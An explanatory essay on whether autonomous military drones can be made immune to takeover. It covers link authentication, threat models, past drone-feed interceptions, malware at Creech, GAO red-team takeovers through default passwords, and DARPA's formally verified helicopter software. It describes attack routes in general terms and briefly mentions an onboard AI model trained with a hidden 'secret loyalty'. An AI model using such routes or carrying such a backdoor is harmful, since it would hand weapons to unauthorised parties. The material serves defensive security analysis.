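# Can a fully autonomous military system be made immune to takeover?

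## What would it mean to take over a fully autonomous military system?

A fully autonomous military system is a weapon or vehicle that, once activated, chooses targets and carries out its mission without further human input. It may be an aircraft, a boat, a ground vehicle or a missile. Taking over such a system means making it act for someone other than its rightful commander, the person with authority over it under the law and chain of command of the state that fields it. An enemy takes over a drone by turning it back on the troops who launched it, but not by shooting it down. An officer takes one over by sending it against a target that nobody with authority approved.

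People have long worried that remotely piloted drones could be hijacked. An autonomous machine that needs no radio link in flight gives an attacker fewer chances to send it false commands. But it also has no pilot to notice that something is wrong, and an attacker who alters its orders once may not have to do anything more.

### How autonomous the machines are now

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat this as the model of a standard view that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share. They add that some weapons, including missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and landmines, have met the definition for decades.

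In a more recent test, in Sweden in January 2026, a small drone flying over a snow-covered range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone belonged to a BAE Systems Bofors munitions programme, and Scaleout Systems, a company in Uppsala, supplied the AI on board. People set the mission and its limits, and a person pressed the button that started it. The data link stayed up throughout, and a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The test showed that a small drone can detect, rank and attack targets, but not how it would behave if the link were cut, much less if a hacker attacked it. The public evidence is also thin, because BAE's own release about the event leaves out the strike, as TechRadar points out.

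There are also reports from combat. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, cites the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. It also describes the American firm Anduril's Altius drones, which can run a whole mission alone, although Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Policy, as well as engineering, keeps that operator in place. Where only a software setting or a standing procedure separates a supervised weapon from an autonomous one, an attacker who controls the software may be able to remove the supervision.

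### The path of an order

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to search a valley and destroy any armoured vehicle it finds. The order goes first to a ground station, a set of computers on which operators enter the route, the search boundaries and the permitted kinds of target. An operator or malicious software on those computers can enter something other than what the commander ordered, and this change happens before any protection on the radio link applies.

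The radio link carries the mission to the drone, either directly or by satellite. Anyone with a suitable transmitter in the right place can try to interfere with it. Jamming drowns the signal in noise so the drone cannot receive it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine.

The drone's onboard computer receives the message, checks it, stores the mission and steers. A mistake in the software that reads incoming messages can give an attacker access to that computer. Attackers can also get in through parts other than the command radio. Van de Pol (2021), in *Weaponssecurity comply or explain*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, lists radios, radars and maintenance ports as openings that attackers might use even when a weapon has no direct connection to an outside network.

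The onboard computer runs an AI model, a program that learns its behaviour from training examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Here, the model picks out armoured vehicles in the camera image. Whoever trained it or supplied the examples could have shaped what it treats as a target, and might even have given it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The model sends its output to the small controllers that drive the motors and release the weapon. If those controllers act on any command that reaches them over the internal wiring, an attacker with access to that wiring can bypass the AI.

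Four more things stand behind this chain.

- Sensors, such as cameras, radar and satellite-navigation receivers, supply the picture of the world on which the AI model works. An enemy can change that picture with a decoy or a false navigation signal and never touch the software.
- The update service delivers new software and new models. An attacker who controls it can replace the drone's behaviour wholesale. Armed forces cannot simply do away with it: before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, the Department of Defense requires proof that technicians can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.
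- Keys are the secret numbers that make encryption and authentication work. Somebody has to generate them, store them and load them into the drone, and anybody who copies one on the way may later be able to pass for the commander.
- The factory, and the factories that supply it, make the chips and circuit boards. A dishonest manufacturer can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to control the system, before the army ever sees the machine.

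Private companies develop much of the technology that autonomous military systems rely on. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard describes the private sector as the dominant developer of both cyber technologies and the AI that makes machines more autonomous.

### Takeover and its neighbours

Not everything that goes wrong along this path is a takeover. An attacker who jams the link or crashes the drone has disabled it. One who listens to its video feed has eavesdropped, which may get people killed but leaves the drone under its owner's command. An enemy who captures the drone has the hardware but must still get past whatever protects its contents before using it.

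Deception is harder to classify, because a deceived machine may be following its rightful orders perfectly. Deception counts as takeover if the attacker decides the outcome. False navigation signals that make a drone lose its way and fall into a field only disable it. But if the same signals bring it down on an airfield the attacker chose, or a staged scene leads it to bomb a building the attacker chose, the drone is acting for the attacker even though nobody has altered its code.

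A drone that selects targets without a data link has no command link to jam. TechRadar calls such a drone "essentially immune to jamming", a claim people often make for autonomy, but the drone may still depend on satellite navigation, which an enemy can also jam. Resistance to jamming also doesn't prevent someone from tampering with the software before take-off.

Attackers differ mostly in where they start:

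- An outsider has no authorised access to the system, its makers or its operators, and works from a distance, by radio, over a network or by staging what the sensors will see.
- A captor is an outsider who has got hold of a machine and can take it apart in a laboratory.
- A supplier makes or maintains some part of the system and can alter that part before delivery or through an update. An intelligence service that has broken into the company can do the same.
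- An insider misuses access that he or she was legitimately given, as a commander, an operator, a technician or a programmer.

The categories overlap in some cases. A dishonest engineer at a chip maker, for example, is an insider to the company but a supplier to the army.

### Keys, trust and threat models

The main defence of the radio link is authentication, which means checking that a message comes from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it. In the simplest scheme, the ground station and the drone hold the same secret key. The ground station puts the order and the key through a mathematical function and attaches the result, a short tag, to the message. The drone repeats the calculation and discards the order if the tags differ. An attacker who changes even one digit of the order needs a new tag, which can't be computed without the key. A counter in the message lets the drone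 reject a genuine order that an attacker has recorded and sent again.

Guessing the key is impractical if it is long and random. A key of 128 binary digits has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker trying a trillion per second would need roughly 10^19 years to try them all.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, but it does not prove that the message is genuine. With some common methods, an attacker who cannot read a message can still flip chosen digits in it and so change what the receiver unscrambles. Designers therefore use authentication and encryption together, though neither prevents jamming.

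All of this assumes that the computers at both ends work as intended. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do what its rules forbid. In a typical case, a program copies an incoming message into a space in memory too small for it, and the excess overwrites neighbouring instructions. If that happens before the program checks the tag, the attacker doesn't need the key.

Engineers use the term trusted base for the hardware, software, keys and people that must behave correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, even if unwisely. For the authenticated order, the trusted base includes both computers, the software that checks the tag, the process that generated the key, and everyone who could copy the key.

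A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what the attacker can do, and what is assumed to be safe. For example, one threat model might be that the attacker can hear, block, alter and invent any radio message, but has no key and cannot touch either computer. Against that attacker, authentication is about as strong as anything in engineering. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker captures a drone and reads the key from its memory, or if the attacker is the operator at the ground station. In either case, the drone accepts a false order because its tag is correct.

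### Three meanings of "immune"

Absolute immunity would mean that no attack can ever succeed. Conditional immunity means that no attack succeeds within a stated threat model. Economic immunity means that attacks may succeed but take more resources than they are worth.

Careful engineers do not claim absolute immunity, and more effort would not change that. One minor reason is that even with perfect authentication, a random guess at a 128-bit key has one chance in 2^128 of being right. A more serious reason is that nobody can list every possible attack. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification, comes closest to covering all cases at once, but the proof concerns a description of the machine that may leave out its chips, wiring and sensors. The most fundamental reason is that a weapon that accepts orders must rely on some evidence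 that they are valid, such as a key or a code, and whoever holds that evidence can give the orders. Designing a weapon to accept no orders after launch moves the problem to the people who built it, loaded its mission and switched it on.

Conditional immunity is an achievement where engineers can get it, and for some parts of the path they can come very close. Its weakness is that attackers need not stay within the threat model, and they look for an assumption in it that is false.

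A system has economic immunity when a calculating attacker would leave it alone because an attack costs more than its expected gain. This holds when pV is less than C, where C is the cost of the attack, p is its probability of success and V is the gain from success. Much anti-tamper protection, which aims to stop someone who holds a device from reading or changing its contents, is best understood as a way to raise C by making the work slow and expensive. But defenders have to estimate V, and a state at war may value a captured weapon far more than they supposed. If a thousand drones share one flaw, V may rise a thousandfold while C hardly changes. For an insider, C in money and equipment may be close to nothing, leaving only the fear of getting caught as a deterrent.

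### What the rules demand

International texts set few requirements on this point. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particularly harmful arms. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under principle (f), which van de Pol quotes, states developing or acquiring new weapons in this area should consider physical security and "appropriate non-physical safeguards (including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing)". The principle does not commit states to installing any safeguards, and it sets no standard for what would be appropriate.

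On 5 September 2026 the 128 member states agreed by consensus on a longer text, also non-binding. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, focuses on the definition of an autonomous weapon, harm to civilians and human judgment. It doesn't mention hacking or spoofing, so it is unclear from the report whether the new text kept the 2019 wording. In November the members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

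Directive 3000.09 requires much more, though it binds only the US military. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Testers must try the weapon against adaptive adversaries, and monitoring must continue so that the weapon still resists interference after its design or surroundings change. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

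The Department of Defense does not ask for absolute immunity. Its definition of "failure" broadly covers enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys. But in the same glossary, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk. The directive also does not apply to unarmed vehicles, however autonomous. The term "unauthorized parties" fits insiders poorly, since their access is authorised. The listed causes of failure include human error but not deliberate misuse by someone with legitimate access, though the list is open-ended.

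The 2023 text may not stand for long. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential order of 5 June 2026 required an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also addresses the supplier problem by telling agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify military AI without the government's knowledge and approval. Even if a contract forbids a supplier to keep that ability, somebody still has to check whether the supplier has complied.

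Pentagon practice lags behind written policy in at least one respect that bears on takeover, which is the monitoring of systems in use. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

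## How far have outsiders got into military drones and weapons?

In headlines, "hacked" can mean anything from watching a drone's video to flying it. The public cases are easier to compare by what the intruder achieved. Listening means receiving what the machine transmits. Infection means getting hostile software onto one of the system's computers. Disruption means stopping the machine from doing its job. Command means making the machine do something the intruder has chosen, and is the only one of the four that counts as takeover. An attacker doesn't have to go through these in order, since jamming a drone requires no infection, and a spy can listen for years without being able to send the drone anything.

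The best-documented drone cases all involve eavesdropping or malware infection. The strongest public evidence on whether attackers can take control of a weapon comes from the US military's own testers, who attacked American weapons still in development.

### Listening

In 1997 Hezbollah killed 12 Israeli commandos in an ambush in Lebanon. Years later it emerged that Hezbollah had planned the ambush after intercepting unencrypted video from a drone, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Drone Feeds Hacked By British and American Intelligence* (2016).

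American drones had the same weakness more than a decade later. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq were regularly capturing live video from Predator drones with SkyGrabber, a $25.95 program. Officials blamed an unprotected communications link, according to the opening of the story, which appears in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). The video might have helped the militants decide when to hide or move.

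The militants who intercepted the Predator's video could not fly the drone. Military officials said the insurgents had been unable to hack into it or disrupt its video, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SkyGrabber*. IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* reports more cautiously that officials had no evidence that anyone had compromised control. Officials have an interest in saying either, but both statements fit how the interception worked, because SkyGrabber only received a signal that was already in the air. To command the Predator, the militants would have had to transmit something that its onboard computer accepted as an order.

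The Pentagon had known for years that the video was unencrypted, and The Intercept dates the first warnings from military officials to 1999. *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), a post on a Columbia University computer-science site written without inside knowledge of the design, suggests why nobody had fixed it. Equipment that could encrypt video was uncommon around 1995, when the Predator was new, and would have added weight and cost. The military then built many ground stations to the same unencrypted standard, which made it slow to change later.

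Keys were another likely obstacle. The Predator broadcasts its video to many receivers, each of which would need a key, and with a simple scheme an enemy who captured one ground station could watch the video. Soldiers who failed to load the right key would lose the picture in the middle of a fight. The post raises the question of whether such failures might have led to more deaths than the interceptions did. It also disputes the argument that a weak, line-of-sight signal is safe. From a height h, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away, where R is the radius of the Earth. For a drone at 1,500 metres over flat ground, this is just under 140 kilometres, and a good antenna can make up for low power.

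Israel tried to protect its drone video after the 1997 ambush, but British and American intelligence still watched some of it. Under a programme called Anarchist, the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected drone signals from a mountaintop in Cyprus. The Intercept found 20 snapshots in files leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, and several clearly came from Israeli drones between February 2009 and June 2010.

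Many of the feeds were encrypted or scrambled. GCHQ's training manuals describe a scrambling method similar to the one that protected subscription television. Such methods rearrange the pieces of each line of the picture. Neighbouring lines in the original picture look alike, so a computer can unscramble it without the key by trying different arrangements until the lines match. The analysts did this with AntiSky, a free program from the internet. According to the manuals, unscrambling video in nearly real time took considerable computing power, but single frames took little effort. Many of the recovered pictures were grainy or showed only sky.

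In *Israeli UAV descrambling with AntiSky*, Kuhn, a Cambridge researcher who worked on one of these television scrambling systems in 1994, notes that analogue video arrives with very little delay, degrades gradually as the signal weakens instead of cutting out, and recovers quickly after an interruption. These qualities matter to someone flying by camera, so a scrambler designed for analogue television was a natural choice for the military.

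GCHQ's antennas picked up the downlink, the signal from the drone to its controllers. The Intercept's account does not show anyone sending, or trying to send, commands to an Israeli drone. But the agencies wanted early warning of Israeli operations, including a possible strike on Iran, and had little reason to interfere with an ally's aircraft. The files therefore provide almost no evidence of whether they could have interfered.

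### Infection

In September 2011, malicious software turned up on computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, from which American crews flew drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. The two accounts of what happened disagree on important points.

Shachtman's *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (2011) describes a virus in the drone "cockpits" that recorded pilots' keystrokes. It says that officials at Creech knew about the virus for two weeks but did not tell the 24th Air Force, the unit responsible for network defence, which learned of it from the press. Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), published two days later, says that the 24th Air Force found the software itself on 15 September and then told Creech. The statement calls the program a common credential stealer, which collects login details, and says it was not a keystroke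 recorder.

Shachtman reported no sign that the virus had harmed any system or sent sensitive information outside the military, though an investigation was only beginning. Air Force Space Command said the virus was not designed to transmit data or corrupt files, and that the infected computers were separate from the ones pilots used to fly the aircraft. If that is right, whoever wrote the virus had no control over any aircraft and may not have known it had reached a drone base.

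The malware's route is more worrying than the program itself, because the infected network was isolated. The Air Force found the malware on portable hard drives that it had approved for moving information between systems. Isolation slows an attacker down but does not stop software that people carry across on a drive. Separating the network from the flight controls would also protect an autonomous drone less than it protected the Predator, because an autonomous drone's course depends on the computers that prepare its mission.

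### Claims that someone seized a drone in flight

Claims that one side has taken control of the other's drone are common in war, but an intact captured drone is weak evidence of a takeover. Many drones are programmed to hover, land or return to a stored position when they lose their radio link, so a jammed drone may come down undamaged near the people who jammed it. False navigation signals, a flat battery or a malfunction can have the same result. Iran's display of a largely intact American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone in 2011 led to a dispute over whether Iran had taken control of it.

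To show that somebody had seized a drone's command link, investigators would need evidence that jamming or a fault could not explain. The drone's log might contain accepted commands that its operators never sent, or independent witnesses might see it carry out a series of manoeuvres that the attacker had announced beforehand.

Reports from Ukraine and from the 2026 Iran war need to be sorted in this way before they count as evidence of command. Some small drones use hobby parts whose control links have weak authentication or none, and an attacker who copies the right signal may be able to fly them. That would be a real takeover, but it would be little evidence that an attacker could command a drone whose military radio checks every order with a secret key.

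### What the Pentagon's testers could do

The most useful public document for evidence of intruders taking command of weapons is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO reviewed reports of cybersecurity tests that the military carried out between 2012 and 2017 on selected weapon systems, mostly in the later stages of development. GAO does not name the weapons, for reasons of secrecy, but its definition of a major weapon programme covers aircraft, ships, combat vehicles, radios and satellites.

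Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to endanger their missions. In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

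Most of the methods were simple. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software with default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. Another system gave users different permissions but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in them and log in as the administrator.

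A Pentagon test official told GAO that the speed of a break-in is a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years trying to get in. This is a fair objection to the nine-second figure, but it doesn't make the results more reassuring, since it implies that a system that takes a week to break into isn't much safer.

Programme officials already knew about some of the flaws. One earlier assessment had found 20, and only one had been corrected when the next team used the same flaws to take control of the system. Officials said that they had identified a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had reported.

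Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, its operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

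Many programme officials nevertheless believed their weapons were secure, and pointed to the security controls they had installed. Some of these officials' weapons had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Some officials whose weapons had been tested called the tests unrealistic, because the testers had more access and design information than an enemy would. Test organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy is not limited by a fixed deadline or a small budget, and that the extra help allows a short test to simulate an attack by a capable enemy.

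The officials have a point about likelihood, since an enemy would first have to discover what the testers were given. But the flaws are real either way, and an enemy can look up a default password as easily as a tester can.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a remote outsider. GAO separates remote attackers from "near-siders", people who have physical access to a system but no permission to use it, such as a visitor on a tour of a ship. One weapon satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not near-siders or insiders. In describing the two-person team, GAO does not say what kind of access they started with. Their taking full control in a day is therefore evidence that an attacker who already had some access faced few barriers to taking command. It is weaker evidence that an enemy could have gained that initial access by radio.

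The tests also left much unchecked. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. The testers usually imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and did not check for counterfeit parts. In one case the weapon relied on the contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. However, the weapons were unfinished, and their makers may have fixed some flaws before delivery.

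### What has changed since

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that weapon programmes were putting more effort into cybersecurity. All five programmes it looked at (a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile) had carried out or planned cybersecurity assessments during development, and one had changed its design because of the results. But 14 of the 42 major programmes that GAO examined in 2020 had not completed any assessments.

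Three of the five programmes had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The contracts dated from 2015 and 2016, before the armed services had issued detailed instructions, so later ones may be better. GAO said it was too soon to tell whether the new efforts would produce more secure weapons. It also cited a 2019 warning from the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that the gap between the abilities of its cyber test teams and those of hostile states was widening.

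In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered that office to cut staff and drop any work that the law did not require. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the number of programmes under its oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of the reorganisation. Its cyber assessment programme went from ten authorised civilian posts to five, then back up to nine by January 2026. GAO's figures for the whole office add up to 89 such posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* also gives 30 after the order, but a higher starting figure of 126.

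GAO (2026) concluded in its summary of the same review that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can check weapons. The gap is largest for weapons that the Pentagon buys through a faster procedure meant to take no more than five years. Defense News reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts as of February 2026. The government is now less likely to find out if weapons have become easier to hack, though none of this shows that they have.

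Some cybersecurity testing still happens late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes a programme to put new engines and cockpit displays in the B-52 bomber, with two important cybersecurity tests planned only after production begins. Pentagon guidance recommended doing them during development, when flaws are easier to fix. Officials defended the overall production plan as a balance between risk and urgency.

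The same assessment covers "zero trust", an approach in which a network keeps checking users and devices after they have got inside. The Pentagon had not yet issued zero-trust guidance for weapons. Some programmes said they had no zero-trust strategy because their weapon had no network connection. That may sometimes be sensible, but malware reached the computers at Creech even though they were standalone too.

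### How much the record can tell

The public record is a poor sample of what has happened. A state that can command an enemy's drones has a strong reason to keep it secret, because the enemy would fix the vulnerability if it found out. Hezbollah's interception stayed secret for years, and the Anarchist programme became public only through a leak. Failed attacks also leave little trace, and the victims may not recognise them as attacks. A government that has captured a drone, on the other hand, has a motive to exaggerate the skill involved.

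If most takeovers are kept secret, a lack of well-documented cases is weak evidence that they do not happen. Suppose, for illustration, that one successful takeover in ten becomes public, each independently of the others. After five takeovers, the chance that the public has heard of none would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent.

Armed forces say little about their own tests either. *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, by Olejnik, discusses a declassified 2021 Pentagon briefing that listed systems with cybersecurity risks, including a guided missile, a tactical radio and the B-2 bomber, but kept the details secret. Olejnik infers that weapons probably contain flaws that would let an enemy take control. GAO's findings support this for weapons in development, but the briefing alone doesn't, because a cybersecurity risk could be anything from a leak of maintenance data to control of the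 aircraft. Olejnik also cites a French military report that argues outsiders have trouble reaching the flaws because weapons have few points of entry and use unusual technology.

Most of the public drone cases also involve aircraft with remote pilots. A Predator must send video continuously so its crew can fly it, but an autonomous drone can stay silent for most of its mission, which gives an eavesdropper much less to collect. The autonomous drone still depends on ground computers like those infected at Creech. A pilot might notice an aircraft turning the wrong way, but GAO's evidence gives little reason to think operators would notice an intruder before the aircraft turned.

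Outsiders have repeatedly intercepted military drone video, sometimes with cheap equipment, but this did not let them steer the drones. Testers who already had some access to weapons in development have repeatedly gone on to take command of them. They mostly did so through default passwords, unencrypted internal messages and flaws that somebody had already reported, all of which a careful programme can remove. Nobody in these cases had to defeat well-implemented authentication, so the cases provide very little evidence of how a weapon with sound basic security would fare.

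## Can the control software be proved free of exploitable flaws?

Careful developers can eliminate default passwords and unencrypted messages, but mistakes in the software itself are much harder to eliminate, since any large program seems to contain some that nobody has noticed. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that such mistakes will make autonomous weapons critically vulnerable to hacking, and that the only workable remedy is never to deploy them.

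### The argument from complexity

Klincewicz was replying to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who had proposed giving armed robots an "ethical governor", software that would stop any attack that broke the laws of war. Robots do not suffer from stress or battle fatigue, so Arkin expected them to commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do.

Such a governor would have to work out which facts matter in each situation, which philosophers call the frame problem. Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot tries to deduce every consequence of moving the wagon, including irrelevant ones such as the walls keeping their colour, and the bomb explodes before it finishes. The problem is far harder for a weapon that has to tell a civilian from a disguised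 bomber in a city, and Klincewicz expects that only enormously complex software could handle it.

More complex programs have more bugs, and some bugs are vulnerabilities that can let an attacker hijack the weapon. The complex software that makes the weapon behave well therefore also makes it easier to take over. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of 87,000 lines would have roughly 90 to 260 bugs, and an operating system with tens of millions of lines would have tens of thousands.

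Klincewicz does not think firewalls and better security practices would solve the problem, because he thinks a determined attacker can break into any computer. He takes the idea of cutting off all communication with the weapon more seriously, and concedes that this would make it difficult or impossible to hijack. But nobody could then tell the weapon that circumstances had changed, so it would suit only predictable places such as open desert or sea. Removing the radio would also leave other routes open, as the infection at Creech showed. He acknowledges in a note that he assumes hijacked weapons would do more harm than disobedient soldiers, and that he has not measured this.

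The weakest step in the argument is the inference from bugs to hijacking. A bug lets an attacker command a weapon only if the attacker can reach the program that contains it and that program can reach the controls. If engineers can block such programs from reaching the controls, most of the bugs can no longer lead to a takeover.

### Building software that can be checked

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the Pentagon research agency DARPA, tried to prove the control software of real aircraft free of exploitable flaws. DARPA's undated case study, *HACMS*, describes how researchers started with a hobbyist's quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The work on these two aircraft lasted from 2012 to 2017.

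*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues) explains the method. The engineers first wrote a model of the whole system in a formal language. The model lists the computers and programs on board and specifies which of them may exchange data. Each component has a contract stating what it may assume about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its behaviour. An automatic checker tries to prove that these contracts together imply the guarantee the engineers want for the whole aircraft. When the proof fails, the checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events that would break the guarantee.

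One such guarantee concerned the authority of ground stations. The Little Bird uses a NATO protocol that gives each station a level. A station can operate the camera at level 3 but needs level 4 to steer the aircraft. According to *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report by Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that led the work, the engineers checked that a navigation command could reach the flight software only while the current level was 4. This result holds for the model, so the engineers still needed separate evidence, from further proofs or testing, that each real component satisfied its contract.

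They wrote most of the critical components in Ivory, a programming language in which arrays have a fixed length and programmers cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. These restrictions prevent programmers from writing code that would let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory, for example by sending an oversized message. Ivory does not prevent mistakes of logic, so a program could still turn the aircraft left when it should turn right.

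The components also have to stay separate while they run. The kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control over the hardware, enforces this separation. The kernel of an ordinary system such as Linux is so large that it is bound to contain flaws, and a single flaw may let an attacker control the entire computer. The HACMS engineers used seL4, a microkernel, which does only the minimum and leaves tasks such as networking and file storage to programs without special privileges.

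A program running on seL4 can use only the things for which it holds a capability. A capability combines a reference to an object, such as a block of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights over it. If the camera software has no capability for the memory that holds the keys, it cannot read them. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe the main theorems about the kernel:

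- Functional correctness means that everything the kernel's code does matches a written specification.
- Authority confinement means that no component can ever gain more access than the system's written policy allows.
- Integrity means that no component can change data that the policy does not permit it to change, whatever the component does.

If its assumptions hold, the integrity theorem covers every possible sequence of actions by a hostile program, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing can't provide this assurance, because a red team whose first hundred attacks failed might still succeed with the next one.

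The last step is to build the software that the aircraft loads. According to Klein and colleagues, a system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. An error in setting them up could undo the separation, so the engineers built a tool that generates the configuration and the connecting code directly from the architecture model.

### Keeping the camera away from the controls

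Both aircraft have two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground and runs the camera, so an attacker is most likely to get in through it.

In the quadcopter design that Klein and colleagues describe, the camera software and a Wi-Fi link run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. The engineers expected this copy to have vulnerabilities and designed everything around it on the assumption that an enemy already controlled it. A separate component holds the keys and checks the commands, and only that component is connected to the software that passes messages to the flight computer.

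Suppose an attacker breaks in through the Wi-Fi and gains complete control of that Linux system. The virtual machine it runs in cannot access the memory that holds the keys and has no channel to the flight computer. It can pass messages to the component that holds the keys, but that component forwards only properly authenticated commands. The attacker can ruin the video and feed false information to any program that relies on the camera, but cannot issue commands to the aircraft.

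This is a good answer to much of Klincewicz's argument. Engineers could add a million lines of buggy camera software without adding to the code that must be trusted to ensure that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer.

### What the red team could do

DARPA's red team attacked both aircraft before anyone had improved them. They took over the quadcopter easily, in part because its communications were unencrypted. The helicopter took them less than an hour, according to Cofer and colleagues, because of configuration and memory problems in components from other companies. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber-attack. Klein and colleagues date the helicopter attack to 2013 and write that the testers could have crashed the aircraft or sent it anywhere they liked, which clearly counts as takeover. DARPA adds that the red team took control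 remotely, which GAO's report does not establish for the unnamed weapons that its testers seized.

The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. On the helicopter, Boeing's engineers did most of the work. They rewrote the part of the mission software that manages the flight and left the camera software and the data recorder largely unchanged, each in its own virtual machine.

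The red team then had six weeks to break into the improved helicopter, and failed despite having the design documents, models, analysis results and source code. The researchers also gave the team full control of the camera's virtual machine, to imitate an attack that had already succeeded there, but the team could not break out of it. The team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts of the two aircraft that the engineers had rebuilt. According to Cofer and colleagues, the team concluded in its final report that the programme's vehicles withstood most kinds of attack, and did so better than all but a few hardened systems already in service.

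This is impressive evidence. Six weeks is longer than most of the tests GAO reviewed. A hostile state could spend far longer, but it would rarely start with the complete source code.

However, comparing the old and new helicopters does not isolate the effect of the proofs. After the first attack, the engineers added a component that authenticates the ground station, a basic precaution that requires no formal verification. They also split up the mission software and replaced the processor it ran on. Some of the improvement must have come from these changes, and nobody tested a version with them but without the verified kernel.

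### The flight of February 2017

On 9 February 2017, the Little Bird took off from Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona, to face two attacks in flight. Rockwell Collins describes the attacks in the most detail.

In one attack, the red team built a hostile device and plugged it into the USB socket where maintenance crews normally connect a drive for recording data. The device carried a virus meant to spread from the data recorder to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. The attack worked on the old software, but on the new software seL4 confined the virus to the data recorder's virtual machine.

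The other attack imitated a dishonest camera supplier. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. Boeing altered the camera software to report a false point in this mode, on a mountain just outside the area where the helicopter had permission to fly. Separation could not prevent this, because the mode requires the flight software to accept coordinates from the camera. A geo-fence stopped the attack. This simple component kept checking the helicopter's position and speed against a rectangular boundary, and made the helicopter loiter before it could cross. If the false point had been inside the rectangle, the geo-fence would have let the helicopter fly there.

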